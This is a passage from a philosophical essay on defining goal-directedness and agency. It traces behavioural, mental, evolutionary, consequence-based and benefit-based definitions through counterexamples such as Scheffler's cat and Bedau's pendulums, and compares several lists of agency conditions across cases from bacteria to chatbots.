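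They also counted things as simple as a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed. Seven years earlier, the roulette wheel had been their example of a machine without a purpose. Adding a weight gives the wheel a place where it tends to stop, and they now considered that enough. Someone who accepts this can also accept Taylor's pendulum as goal-directed, but is using a much broader notion of goal-directedness than the one the homing torpedo illustrates.

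In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that he had not offered an account of purpose but denied that this weakened his criticisms. He still doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. He also raised the problem of missing goals. In an example of Tugby's, scientists spend years searching for a chemical element that does not exist. Their search has a goal, but the element cannot send them signals.

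### Braithwaite's varied conditions and Sommerhoff's correlations

Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher, did not start from feedback. In 1953 he proposed that goal-directed behaviour is plastic, meaning that it leads to the same outcome under a variety of conditions. Take an animal in some state e, in surroundings f. Together these set off a chain of causes and effects. Braithwaite's term for the conditions under which the chain ends in a particular outcome Γ is the "variancy":

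$$V_\Gamma(e) = \{\, f : \text{the chain from } e \text{ in conditions } f \text{ ends in } \Gamma \,\}$$

Suppose a cat would catch a mouse if the mouse ran left, ran right or hid in a shoe, but not if it climbed a curtain. The variancy for catching the mouse then has three members. Plasticity is defined without reference to what the cat wants. Behaviour is plastic if its variancy has more than one member, and more plastic the larger the variancy is.

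Sommerhoff's 1950 definition concerns how a response fits its circumstances. When the radar of an automatic anti-aircraft gun detects an aircraft, the aircraft's position affects both where it will be a few seconds later and where the gun will point. Had the aircraft been a hundred metres further north, the gun would have pointed further north too, and the shell would still have hit. Sommerhoff calls this match "directive correlation". He adds that the matching things must be independent, in the sense that no law of nature fixes one given the other, so the gun could have pointed anywhere, wherever the aircraft was.

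This independence condition was meant to exclude things like the pendulum, whose position determines the pull on it at every moment. Later work on the behavioural approach consists largely of attempts to state the condition correctly.

### Empty mouseholes and bowls of cream

Israel Scheffler raised two problems for Braithwaite's account of goal-directedness in 1959 and again in 1963. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) explains them using Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing ever emerges.

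Behavioural definitions can exclude behaviour that has a goal but does not achieve it. A cat may hunt a mouse when there is no mouse, and a dog may paw at the closed door of a cave when nobody opens it. Braithwaite's definition excludes both, because it requires that the behaviour lead to the outcome in various ways, and here it does not lead there at all. A definition based on negative feedback excludes the cat's hunting, because a mouse that does not exist sends no signals. Sommerhoff's definition excludes a gun's tracking of a false radar echo, because there is no aircraft position for its aim to match.

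The definition could be relaxed so that the outcome need not occur, as long as the behaviour is of a kind that could lead to it. Scheffler's other problem then arises, because the definition gives the cat goals it may not have. The crouching cat's behaviour fits catching a mouse, but it also fits catching a bird that might come out of the hole. If a bowl of cream appeared nearby, the cat would go and drink it, whichever side of the room it was on. The variancy for drinking cream therefore has many members too, so the relaxed definition implies that the cat at the mousehole is after cream.

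Requiring that the behaviour make the outcome more likely would rule out cream as the cat's goal, since crouching at the hole improves its chances of catching a mouse but not of getting cream. But this requirement would not determine whether the cat is after mice in particular or any small animal that might use the hole, or whether it wants to eat the mouse or play with it, because crouching makes all of these outcomes more likely.

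Several philosophers tried to identify a goal by asking what would happen if the missing object appeared. On this proposal, a cat waiting at a hole is after a mouse if and only if it would persistently pursue and catch a mouse that emerged. But many things can interfere. Tugby imagines an owner who offers the cat some salmon just as a mouse appears. The cat would lose interest in the mouse and fail to catch it, although it had been hunting a mouse until then. Lowell Nissen had earlier described a person who means to unlock a door but would give up after seeing how formidable the lock is.

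One can add the condition that the cat must stay in the same psychological and physical state while the mouse is there. This deals with the salmon, because the salmon changes what the cat is interested in. It does not deal with Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that regularly misjudges its attack and wounds its victims without killing them. The bird would do the same to any new victim, so the definition implies that its goal is to wound.

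Andrew Woodfield, who did not hold a behavioural theory himself, considered adding the condition that the outcome would occur if there were no obstacles. We then need to define an obstacle. A complete list would never end, and defining an obstacle as anything that prevents the outcome would make the condition empty, since even a stone on a beach would reach the moon if nothing prevented it.

### Water in the blood and a marble in a bowl

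Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, gave the most detailed behavioural definition in 1961 and defended a revised version in 1977. He held that goal-directed behaviour must be both plastic and persistent. It is plastic if the system can reach its goal by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if the system compensates for disturbances and stays on course, at least within certain limits.

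His main example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. In the simplified version in Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If the animal drinks or sweats, both change their rates until the concentration is normal again.

To make this exact, Nagel lists the parts of the system that affect the goal state and gives each a variable. Let d be the water entering the blood from drinking, m the water from the muscles and k the water the kidneys remove, all in the same units per minute. The level is steady when

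$$d + m - k = 0$$

Suppose d is 1, m is 1 and k is 2, and the animal then drinks so much that d rises to 4. If nothing else changed, the sum would be 3 and the blood would keep getting more dilute. Nagel calls a change like this rise in d a primary variation, because by itself it would take the system out of its goal state. If m then drops to 0 and the kidneys work faster for a while to remove the excess, raising k to 4, the sum returns to 0. On Nagel's definition, the system is goal-directed because its parts compensate for primary variations in this way.

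The range of variations a system can cope with measures how goal-directed it is. Kidneys that can handle any value of d from −1 (when the animal sweats) to 5 make a system more goal-directed than kidneys that can only handle values from 0 to 3. But if one system copes with values from −1 to 3 and another with values from 0 to 5, neither range includes the other, so ranking them raises the same difficulty as ranking a bacterium and a chess program.

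But a marble in a bowl passes both tests. Wherever we release it inside the bowl, it ends up at the bottom, so it is plastic. If we push it up the side, it rolls back, so it is persistent. Nagel acknowledged that his two conditions apply to "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored". Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. The definition has to exclude marbles and pendulums but include goal-directed systems that hold an equilibrium, such as the kidneys and muscles.

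One could accept that the marble has a goal. Nagel objected that almost everything would then be goal-directed and the word would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that broken systems would have the wrong goals. If a thermostat's sensor jams so that it keeps the room at 40 degrees, it is plastic and persistent with respect to that temperature, so we would have to call this its goal, when we want to say it is malfunctioning. Rosenblueth and Wiener's remarks about the runaway weapon suggest that they would have accepted this result. The disagreement is partly about whether a machine's goal is what it does or what it is supposed to do.

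It may also be enough to say that the marble is much less goal-directed than a homing missile. Tugby wonders why Nagel did not say this, since Nagel already thought that goal-directedness comes in degrees. Tugby cites Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock as recent writers who have developed the idea. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, warn against the urge to divide things in two where little is gained by it. On the degree view the marble is no counterexample, but the definition only ranks things by how goal-directed they are. Anyone who wants to say which things have goals at all still has to choose a cutoff.

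Another suggestion is that a plastic and persistent system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it maintains. Bedau objects that there would then be no goal-directed systems without human beings, and that undiscovered species would have no goals. He adds that a person can care a great deal about whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl without giving the marble a goal.

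### More and more complicated pendulums

Following Sommerhoff, Nagel preferred to add the condition that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent, so that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. But he did not make clear which variables he meant. Bedau considers six versions and finds fault with all of them.

The simplest version requires only that at least two independent variables govern the system. This excludes an ideal pendulum, but it includes one whose bob hangs from a rubber band that lengthens and shortens with the air temperature, because temperature and gravity both affect its motion and neither can be worked out from the other. It also includes a pendulum hung from a balloon, where gravity weakens slightly as changes in air pressure carry it higher. Neither pendulum has a goal. Most real pendulums also meet the condition,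 since wear and air resistance affect them independently of gravity.

A defender could say that temperature and air pressure don't count because they do not push the bob back, and that a goal-directed system needs at least two independent forces that return it to its goal. The blood has two, from the kidneys and from the muscles, while the rubber and balloon pendulums have only gravity. But if we give the pendulum a steel bob and put a magnet underneath, both gravity and magnetism pull the bob back, and the magnet doesn't give the pendulum a goal. The condition may also exclude too much, since a governor corrects a steam engine's speed by moving a single valve.

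Gravity and the magnet do not work together, however, so one might require that the restoring forces also be coordinated. This would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, because each responds only to the concentration of water in the blood and not to what the other is doing. Bedau adds that some complicated equilibrium systems would still meet the definition.

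The fourth version requires the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring forces. In a pendulum they are not, because the restoring force balances the disturbing force at each moment. But persistence also requires the response R to balance the disturbance D, so that R = −D within certain limits, whereas independence requires that any value of R be possible with any value of D. No working system can meet both requirements, so the condition excludes almost everything that has a goal. This objection does not depend on intuitions about pendulums.

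Woodfield had made a similar criticism, and Nagel answered it in 1977. His revised condition requires the variables to be independent except for the balance the system itself produces. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine and swing outward as it speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. If we disconnect the governor, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed, so the two are connected only by how the engine is built, not by any law of nature. Nagel thought that the laws of nature alone produce the balance in a pendulum.

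Bedau replies that the marble meets the revised condition after all. If we smash the bowl or slice off its sides, the marble no longer returns when we push it, so its return depended on how the marble and bowl were arranged and not only on the laws of nature. We can also change the arrangement without destroying anything, by lifting the marble out and putting it on the table, where it will not roll back into the bowl. This answers a defender who might object that disconnecting a governor leaves all its parts intact, while smashing a bowl destroys one.

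The last version, which Bedau takes from Robert Van Gulick, requires that the causal connection between disturbance and response not be simple and direct. This seems to correctly exclude a marble and include a woodpecker looking for grubs. Bedau's counterexample is an absurd machine. A steel bob hangs by a rubber band from a balloon and swings over an electromagnet, and the whole pendulum hangs from the bob of another pendulum. The apparatus is in a chamber without gravity. A distant waterfall drives the generator that powers the magnet, and the temperature of the chamber, and so the length of the rubber band, depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. Bedau argues that we could go on complicating the machine forever without giving it a goal.

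This example is less conclusive than the others. The waterfall and the traffic complicate the explanation of the band's length and the strength of the pull on the bob, but neither responds when we push the bob, and the magnet still simply pulls it back. Someone could therefore require indirectness specifically between the error and the correction, as in a thermostat, where a sensor registers the error and a separate heater acts on it. Bedau says that definitions in terms of internal structure run into similar problems, and he concludes that marbles and pendulums are not goal-directed because their behaviour doesn't benefit anything, rather than because they lack complexity.

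Most of these examples also work only if we share Bedau's judgement that no pendulum has a goal. Tugby doubts that arguments of this kind settle much, because they rest on intuitions about what falls under a concept. Someone who already calls a compass goal-directed will not give up a definition because of a pendulum. But Scheffler's cat is still a problem for them, because counting more things as goal-directed does not help to decide which goal a thing has.

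The table lists each definition with its counterexamples. "Too wide" means that the definition includes something without a goal, "too narrow" means that it excludes something with a goal, and "wrong goal" means that it attributes to something a goal it does not have.

| Definition | Counterexample | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Active behaviour that one may interpret as directed to a final condition | Firework that lands beside a tree | Too wide |
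| The same | Vulture soaring in search of carrion | Too narrow |
| Control by negative feedback from the goal | Cat at an empty mousehole | Too narrow |
| Braithwaite: the same outcome under varied conditions | Cat at an empty mousehole | Too narrow |
| The same, but the outcome need not occur | Cat that would also drink cream | Wrong goal |
| What would happen if the missing thing appeared | Cat that salmon would distract | Too narrow |
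| The same, with the animal's state held fixed | Bird that wounds but never kills | Wrong goal |
| Sommerhoff: response matched to circumstances | Gun that tracks a false radar echo | Too narrow |
| Nagel: plasticity and persistence | Marble in a bowl | Too wide |
| The same, plus human interest in the outcome | Undiscovered species | Too narrow |
| Nagel's two conditions, plus two independent variables | Rubber and balloon pendulums | Too wide |
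| Plus two independent restoring forces | Magnetic pendulum | Too wide |
| Plus coordination between those forces | Kidneys and muscles | Too narrow |
| Plus independence of disturbing and restoring forces | Nearly every working goal-directed system | Too narrow |
| Plus independence apart from the system's own balancing | Marble and broken bowl | Too wide |
| Plus an indirect causal connection | Elaborate pendulum | Too wide |

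## Definitions by mind, programme, history or benefit, and what the failures show

Scheffler's cat was a counterexample to several behavioural definitions because nothing it did at the empty mousehole settled what it was after. Other writers have instead based their definitions on the cat's mind, instructions in its genes, the history that led it to behave this way, or the good the behaviour does. These definitions handle some cases that behavioural definitions got wrong, but critics have found problems with them too.

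### Wanting and states like it

The simplest account of the cat's behaviour is that it wants a mouse. It can want one when there is no mouse, and it can want a mouse without wanting the cream it would also drink. The want exists before the cat acts, so we don't have to suppose that a future mouse makes it crouch now.

Woodfield (1976) looked for a single account of human, animal and machine goals. According to *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022), Woodfield thinks that our core concept of goal-directedness is wanting to achieve something, and that we extend it to any process that comes from an inner state suitably analogous to wanting. A thermostat's setting, for example, makes the heater run until the room is warm enough, much as a want drives someone until she has satisfied it. But the analogy is only partial, because the setting doesn't compete with other wants or draw on beliefs.

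Woodfield's account is close to a prototype account, because it has a central case and other things qualify by resembling it. But it requires every goal-directed process to come from an inner state of the right sort, whereas a prototype account could include a process without such a state if it had enough other features. Woodfield's account is therefore a definition that includes a judgement of similarity, and it leaves borderline cases where that judgement is unclear.

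Nagel objected that a tadpole's development into a frog is goal-directed, although the genetic material that steers it is nothing like a desire or a belief. Okasha agrees that growth is not much like the deliberate pursuit of a goal. A defender of Woodfield could reply that tadpoles have no goal of becoming frogs and that biologists who say so are speaking loosely. Okasha thinks the broader idea that talk of goals in biology is partly anthropomorphic may be defensible. The disagreement is then about whether the tadpole counts as goal-directed at all.

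### Mayr's evolved programmes

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought that organisms inherit their goals. In his 1992 account, an evolved programme guides a goal-directed process to an endpoint, where it stops. By "programme" he mainly meant instructions in DNA, though he allowed that learning can modify the programmes of higher animals. A salmon's goal is the stream where it hatched, and a swimming bacterium's goal is water with more oxygen. Mayr thought that negative feedback makes such processes more precise but isn't what makes them goal-directed.

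Nagel replied that the knee reflex also follows an evolved programme but doesn't seem to be goal-directed. Mayr could answer that the reflex normally helps a standing person stay upright, and looks pointless only when a doctor triggers it with a hammer.

Nagel's main objection was that nobody can observe the programme, so we must be judging whether a process has a goal by some other means. Okasha finds this unconvincing, because how we recognise something is a different question from what makes it what it is.

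Okasha himself objects that there may be no such programmes. Genes help to cause all the processes Mayr had in mind, but their activity often depends on triggers in the environment, so the genome is not a fixed set of instructions that starts a process and guides it to completion. Mayr allowed for learning, but this doesn't solve the problem because he still needed the programme to start the process.

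### Wright's appeal to consequences

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that behaviour has a goal if it tends to produce some result and occurs because of that tendency. A rat that presses a lever because earlier presses brought food fits this definition. A marble rolling in a bowl does not, because gravity would pull it down whether or not rolling tended to end at the bottom. The definition also allows for failure, since a cat's crouching at mouseholes can tend to catch mice even if a particular hole is empty.

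Wright distinguished goals from functions, using the example of plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. He concluded from experiments with artificial light that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, while the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha corrects the biology, since the movement probably helps plankton avoid predators, but he accepts that goal and function can differ. This creates a difficulty for Wright. If plankton move as they do because their ancestors escaped predators by moving that way, then the movement occurs because it tends to produce safety, and his definition seems to make safety a goal as well as a function.

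Animal psychologists also disagree with Wright's definition in some cases. To test whether behaviour is goal-directed, Anthony Dickinson trains a rat to press a lever for food and then conditions it to stop valuing the food. If the rat keeps pressing, he counts the pressing as a habit, not goal-directed action. But the rat still presses because pressing used to bring food, so the pressing appears to be goal-directed under Wright's definition.

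Impossible goals are even harder for Wright. Nothing an inventor does tends to produce a perpetual motion machine, so she can't be doing it because it tends to produce one. A natural reply is that she acts because she believes it will produce one, but then her belief gives her the goal. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* defends Wright against a rival analysis, but its argument also suggests that the everyday notion of goal-directedness is closely connected with belief and desire.

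### Benefit

Bedau thinks the marble in the bowl lacks a goal because its behaviour benefits nothing, and he tests this view by giving the marble a use. In one case, an imaginary creature has an organ in which a marble-like object sits in a bowl-like one, and the creature keeps its balance as long as the object stays at the bottom. In another, people put the bowl on a surface and watch the marble to see how stable the surface is. In both cases the marble moves just as before, but it is now part of a system with a goal.

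One could object that the creature and the people make the system more complex as well as giving it something to benefit. Bedau replies that a solar system with many planets, moons and comets could also contain a simple part that returns to equilibrium, and that this would not give the part or the whole a goal.

Defining agents by benefit requires an account of what makes one thing good for another. Bedau says that water is good for a plant because the plant can be better or worse off, whatever anyone else wants from it. A steady flow of water also keeps a whirlpool going in an emptying bath, but the whirlpool has no interests. He admits that explaining why plants have interests and whirlpools don't would require a theory of value.

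People also pursue goals that do nobody any good. Bedau says in a note that benefit is necessary but not sufficient, and that the condition is met if an appropriate person believed or intended the behaviour to be of value. The benefit can therefore be real, believed or intended. A critic could say that this is turning into the string of alternatives that Longworth and Scarantino use to express cluster concepts. Bedau could answer that all three alternatives still have value in common.

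Defining agency by benefit also leaves open whose goal a behaviour serves. In Okasha's example, a parasitic fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The climb passes Bedau's test because it benefits something, in this case the fluke, but it is bad for the ant.

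Okasha concludes from such cases that we can treat an organism as an agent only if its traits mostly serve one overall goal, a condition he calls unity of purpose. An infected ant partly lacks this, because its foraging serves its own survival but its climbing serves the fluke's. So a thing could have many goal-directed processes without being much of an agent.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the question from the observer's side. In *True Believers*, he contrasts the view that whether someone has a belief is an objective internal matter, like whether she has a virus, with the view that it is a matter of interpretation, like whether she has style. He wanted to keep something of both.

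His proposal rests on three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. In the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict what their computers will do. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever furthers those desires if those beliefs are true.

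jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reads Dennett as saying that no fact independent of observers settles whether something is an agent. But how well the intentional stance predicts a thing's behaviour, from a given observer's point of view, is an objective fact. On this reading we should ask how much sense it makes to treat something as an agent, given what we know about it.

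We could predict that a marble will roll to the bottom of a bowl by saying that it wants to be there and believes that rolling will get it there. Jonathan Bennett offers a way to exclude such cases in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many signals, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. We can explain them together by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. By this standard a marble has no wants, because gravity and the shape of the bowl already explain everything it does. A simple thermostat probably has none either.

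Dennett's approach seems to make agency depend on how much the observer knows. Someone who could calculate every movement of our bodies would not need to attribute beliefs to us. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces Dennett's answer, which is that such an observer would still miss something real. He imagines a Martian who charts every physical path that events take, and an Earthling who predicts the outcome from people's beliefs and desires. The Earthling's success would look like a miracle to anyone without the intentional stance, because people's plans survive many physical disturbances.

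The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection in a comment on jbkjr's post. The stance may have predicted a system's past behaviour, but that doesn't explain why its predictions should hold in new circumstances, as arguments about dangerous AI systems require. jbkjr replied that we can also demand predictions that hold in new circumstances, but agreed that this needs further assumptions about how the system works inside.

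Okasha gives the example of *Portia* spiders, which make long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and seem to study the terrain before setting off. Someone taking the intentional stance would say that the spider plans its route, but experiments show that it follows a simple rule based on whether it sees horizontal lines. Taking the intentional stance would therefore give good predictions of its ordinary hunts but could give wrong ones where the lines led away from the prey.

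In another comment on the same post, Chris Leong suggests that concepts are generally clusters, and that what people mean by agency includes both being predictable in Dennett's way and how the thing works inside. His example is a metal ball moved by a hidden magnet. It may look like an agent, but people who know about the magnet will not count the ball by itself as one.

### Okasha's doubts

Mayr and Nagel disagreed about how to define goal-directedness, but both assumed they already knew which things were goal-directed, apart from a few problem cases. They treated goal-directedness as a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature whether or not anyone notices it. Okasha gives three reasons to doubt that it is one.

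Biologists rarely use the term "goal-directed". Okasha searched a database of articles published from 1900 to 2021 for "goal-directed" or "goal-directedness" in the title, abstract or keywords. Only 198 of the 14,105 results were in biology journals, though the term is common in neuroscience and psychology. As he says, this is weak evidence, because scientists can study a property without using that word for it.

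The supposed members also have little in common. They include embryo growth, tissue healing, migration, writing an article and the running of an engine. An explanation of how a salamander regrows a limb doesn't help explain how a salmon finds its stream. But this doesn't rule out a natural kind. Birds and bees fly by different means, yet flight is a real ability they share.

Finally, psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. Okasha suggests that theorists may do this too. A firefly's mating display, a tadpole's growth and an immune system's production of cells may have nothing in common except that each looks to us as if the system had a goal or somebody had designed it with one in mind. We would then be projecting goals onto nature rather than finding them there. Woodfield's view is different because it requires a likeness between inner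 states, whereas projection requires only that we react to these things in the same way. But a tendency to see too many goals doesn't show that there are none.

Okasha thinks the category can survive only if its members share something in their internal mechanism. His best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps cause the behaviour. The representation need not be conscious. A system might, for instance, compare its actual state with the represented one and act to reduce the difference. This would explain why human action counts as goal-directed even when people are erratic, change their minds or give up. It is less clear that this account covers embryos, because the genome would have to represent the adult animal, and philosophers disagree about whether genes represent anything.

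### From failed definitions to family resemblance

It is tempting to conclude from all these failures that goal-directed things share only a family resemblance. How strongly the failures support this depends on how independent they were. Suppose, for illustration, that we begin by thinking it 50 per cent likely that a classical definition exists, and that if one does, each independent attempt has a one in ten chance of finding it. After n failures, the probability that there is a definition is

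$$\frac{0.9^n}{1 + 0.9^n}$$

The behavioural theorists and their critics together considered about fifteen definitions, counting each amendment separately. Fifteen independent failures would lower the probability to 17 per cent. But most of the fifteen amend an earlier definition, and nearly all define the goal in terms of outward behaviour. If they amount to only three independent attempts, the probability falls only to 42 per cent.

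Behavioural definitions may also have failed because an inner state, not behaviour, determines what a thing's goal is. If so, they should go wrong when a creature fails to reach its goal or when its behaviour fits several goals, and they do. Woodfield, Mayr, Wright and Bedau looked beyond behaviour and still met objections. But some of these objections concern facts, such as whether genetic programmes exist, and others concern which things belong in the category. Neither kind shows that the category's members have no common feature.

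If people project goals onto things, a common feature would be missing for a different reason. Even Nagel, in a passage quoted in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, left open whether the distinction between what is goal-directed and what is not always has an objective basis. He noted that before Newton people counted falling stones and rising smoke as goal-directed. But people also seem able to correct these judgements. Most stopped attributing goals to stones once they had a better account of why stones fall, just as someone might change her mind about whether an animal is a dog.

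Or the search may be unfinished. In 2024 Tugby proposed that a goal-directed system has powers that are by nature directed at an outcome, even if the outcome never occurs. The cat's behaviour could then be directed at catching a mouse even if no mouse comes. But Tugby takes directedness as basic, whereas the behavioural theorists hoped to explain it. Daniel McShea thinks that goal-directed things are guided from outside, by a field large enough to direct them almost wherever they start or wander.

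Some definitions may also fail because they treat several concepts as one. Mayr and Nagel would count an insect flying towards a light as goal-directed, while researchers on animal minds contrast such instincts with goal-directed behaviour. No single definition can satisfy both groups, but each concept could still have its own definition.

An experiment could help separate these explanations. Suppose engineers build two toy boats that return to a dock whenever someone pushes them away. One boat stores the dock's position, compares it with its own and steers accordingly. A magnet in the dock pulls the other one back. We tell people how both boats work and ask which has a goal.

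If the earlier definitions described the wrong level, informed people should come to agree that only the boat with the stored position has a goal. If people project goals onto things, their answers should depend more on how the boats look and on who is watching than on how the boats work. If "goal" is a cluster concept, the stored position should count towards a boat having a goal, but a boat without it could still qualify by having enough other features, such as steering round obstacles or setting off unprompted. The experiment can't show whether the search for a definition is merely unfinished, because only a definition that also correctly classified cases its inventor hadn't considered would show that.

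Answers about toy boats would mainly reveal people's concept, so researchers would also have to look inside things that almost everyone agrees have goals. They could start with Nagel's kidneys and muscles. If physiologists found nothing in the body that represents the normal concentration of water in the blood, and informed people still said that maintaining that concentration was a goal, then an inner representation could not be a necessary condition for having a goal.

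## Which cases are taken as typical agents

Researchers can study the internal workings of things that clearly have goals only if they agree on which things those are. Such agreement matters even more under a prototype account of "agent", where every case is judged by how similar it is to typical ones. Some philosophers take a person who acts for reasons as the typical agent, while others start from an insect or a single cell.

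### The reflective adult and the insect

Donald Davidson started from the case of the adult human. In his 1963 essay *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, a person acts for a reason when she wants something, believes that acting in a certain way will get it, and acts because of that want and belief. Davidson later held that someone is the agent of an event if there is at least one description under which he did it intentionally. A man who flips a switch because he wants light, and thereby also alerts a prowler outside, is the agent of alerting the prowler because he flipped the switch intentionally. He would not be the agent of tripping over a rug. Davidson also argued that only creatures with language have beliefs, which implies that dogs do not act in this sense.

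Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that action is not limited to people. A spider moves its legs when it walks, but if a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them, the same movements merely happen to it. For Frankfurt, a movement is an action when the creature guides it, and guiding doesn't require constant intervention. A driver coasting downhill may leave the controls alone because he is happy with the car's course, but he is still guiding it. Tyler Burge went further in 2009 and described "primitive agency", which is coordinated behaviour that comes from the whole organism and not just from one of its parts. He counts the swimming of a paramecium, a single-celled creature, as an action, although he thinks the paramecium perceives nothing.

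Don Ross reverses the usual order in *Why people are atypical agents* (2002), taking simple goal-directed systems governed by feedback, such as insects, as the prototypes. He counts people as agents only "by extension", in the same sense as countries and corporations. He argues that this makes the use of the concept more consistent, given what the behavioural sciences have found. One possible reason to agree is that economists usually assume an agent has consistent preferences, and an insect may fit this assumption better than a person who sets an early alarm at night but would rather sleep in when it rings.

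Ross doesn't deny that people are agents, so he and a follower of Davidson could agree about people and still disagree about machines. In the exemplar model, each mismatch on the five features in the earlier table halves the similarity. A chess program plans, gets round obstacles and corrects for its opponent's moves, but it doesn't act unprompted or maintain its own boundary. It differs from a human on two features (similarity 0.25) and from an insect on three (0.125). The thermostat differs from a human on three (0.125) and from an insect on two (0.25). So someone who compares things with a human will rank the chess program above the thermostat, and someone who compares them with an insect will do the reverse, even if they agree about every feature.

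### Four lists of conditions

Other writers list conditions for being an agent. *Degrees of Agency* (2022), a blog post, compares several of these lists and quotes two by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. Their 2011 list requires states that represent how things are, states that motivate the system, and a capacity to process both and act on them. A small robot that finds cylinders and stands them upright meets these conditions. Their 2006 list also required the system to be rational and to have these properties across a range of possible circumstances. List and Pettit wanted to show that groups, such as courts and companies, can be agents.

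Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, require three things:

- Interactivity: the system changes state in response to a stimulus.
- Autonomy: it can also change state without one.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which it changes state.

They add that whether something meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to record. One of their examples is Menace, a machine made of matchboxes that learns noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position on the board and holds coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose a move, adds beads of that colour after a win or a draw, and removes one after a loss. An observer who records only the results of many games will see Menace's way of playing change, so at that level it is adaptable and an agent. It is neither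 if the observer also records what is in the boxes, because Menace then appears to follow one fixed rule applied to changing contents.

In *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, Floridi accepts that software that learns is an agent to a user who cannot see its code but not to someone who can. Agency then depends heavily on what the observer leaves out. A complete physical description of a human being might also show fixed laws acting on changing states, in which case no human would be adaptable at that level of description.

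Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 artificial intelligence textbook sets the least demanding condition. They count anything as an agent if it "can be viewed as" perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors, such as a robot's arms. In a later edition, they explain that the notion is a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They say that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", but that this would hardly help anyone understand it.

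Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, object that most such definitions rely on undefined words like "perceive" and "act". They propose three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

- Individuality: the system itself, and not an observer, sets the boundary between it and its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the active source of what passes between it and its surroundings.
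- Normativity: it regulates this exchange according to norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail.

A kitten warmed by its mother doesn't meet the second condition, because the mother does the warming. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease don't meet the third, because they aren't directed at a goal. A bacterium swimming toward food meets all three.

The second condition has to cover a gliding bird, which the 1943 account of purposeful behaviour excluded because the wind supplies the energy. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for the side that changes the terms of the interaction. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of its environment and Q the conditions under which they affect each other:

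$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S)$$

Here p stands for some of the conditions in Q, and the last equation means that during some period T the system's own state changes them. A diver and someone who slips off a cliff fall in almost the same way, but the diver's muscles caused the change from standing to falling. Similarly, a gliding bird makes slight wing movements that change how the wind carries it.

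### Eight cases

The table applies the four lists to eight cases, using the 2011 version of List and Pettit's list. Some verdicts are the authors' own, such as Barandiaran and colleagues' on the bacterium, and those of List and Pettit and of Floridi and Sanders on organisations. Many of the others come from applying the conditions in ways the authors might dispute.

| Case | List and Pettit | Floridi and Sanders | Barandiaran and colleagues | Russell and Norvig |
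|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Yes: acts on beliefs and desires | Yes: responds, starts things and learns | Yes, except for tremors and the like | Yes: has senses and limbs |
| Dog | Yes: remembers where food is and wants it | Yes: learns new responses | Yes: acts to stay alive | Yes: has senses and limbs |
| Insect (a honey bee) | Yes: finds its hive by remembered views | Yes: learns which flowers to visit | Yes: forages to keep itself going | Yes: has senses, legs and wings |
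| Bacterium | Unclear: detects food but may not represent it | Depends on whether its chemistry is recorded | Yes: swims to the food that sustains it | Yes: has receptors and flagella |
| Thermostat | Unclear: its reading may not be a representation | No: only responds, by a fixed rule | No: somebody else sets its norm | Yes: has a sensor and a switch |
| Company | Yes: forms judgements and plans | Yes: changes its own strategies | Left open | Yes: takes in reports and acts through staff |
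| Chess program | Yes: represents the board and seeks a win | Only if it learns and the code is hidden | No: people set the aim of winning | Yes: takes in positions and makes moves |
| Chatbot without tools | Unclear: may lack beliefs and goals | Doubtful: does nothing between messages | No: its replies do not sustain it | Yes: takes in text and produces text |

All four lists include the human, the dog and the bee. For each of the other five cases, either the lists differ or at least one verdict is left open. The differences partly reflect the authors' interests. Barandiaran and colleagues model their definition on the simplest living cell, and theirs is the only list that clearly includes the bacterium and excludes all three machines. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran still treats agency as extending from the protocell, a precursor of living cells, to humans. Russell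 and Norvig write for people who build programs, and everything in the table meets their condition.

The match is imperfect, however. Floridi and Sanders wanted to include artificial agents but exclude an ordinary thermostat. List and Pettit's conditions resemble Davidson's appeal to beliefs and desires, yet a robot that stands cylinders upright meets them. A theory could also influence the choice of examples, since someone who already thinks that agents must sustain themselves will naturally choose a cell.

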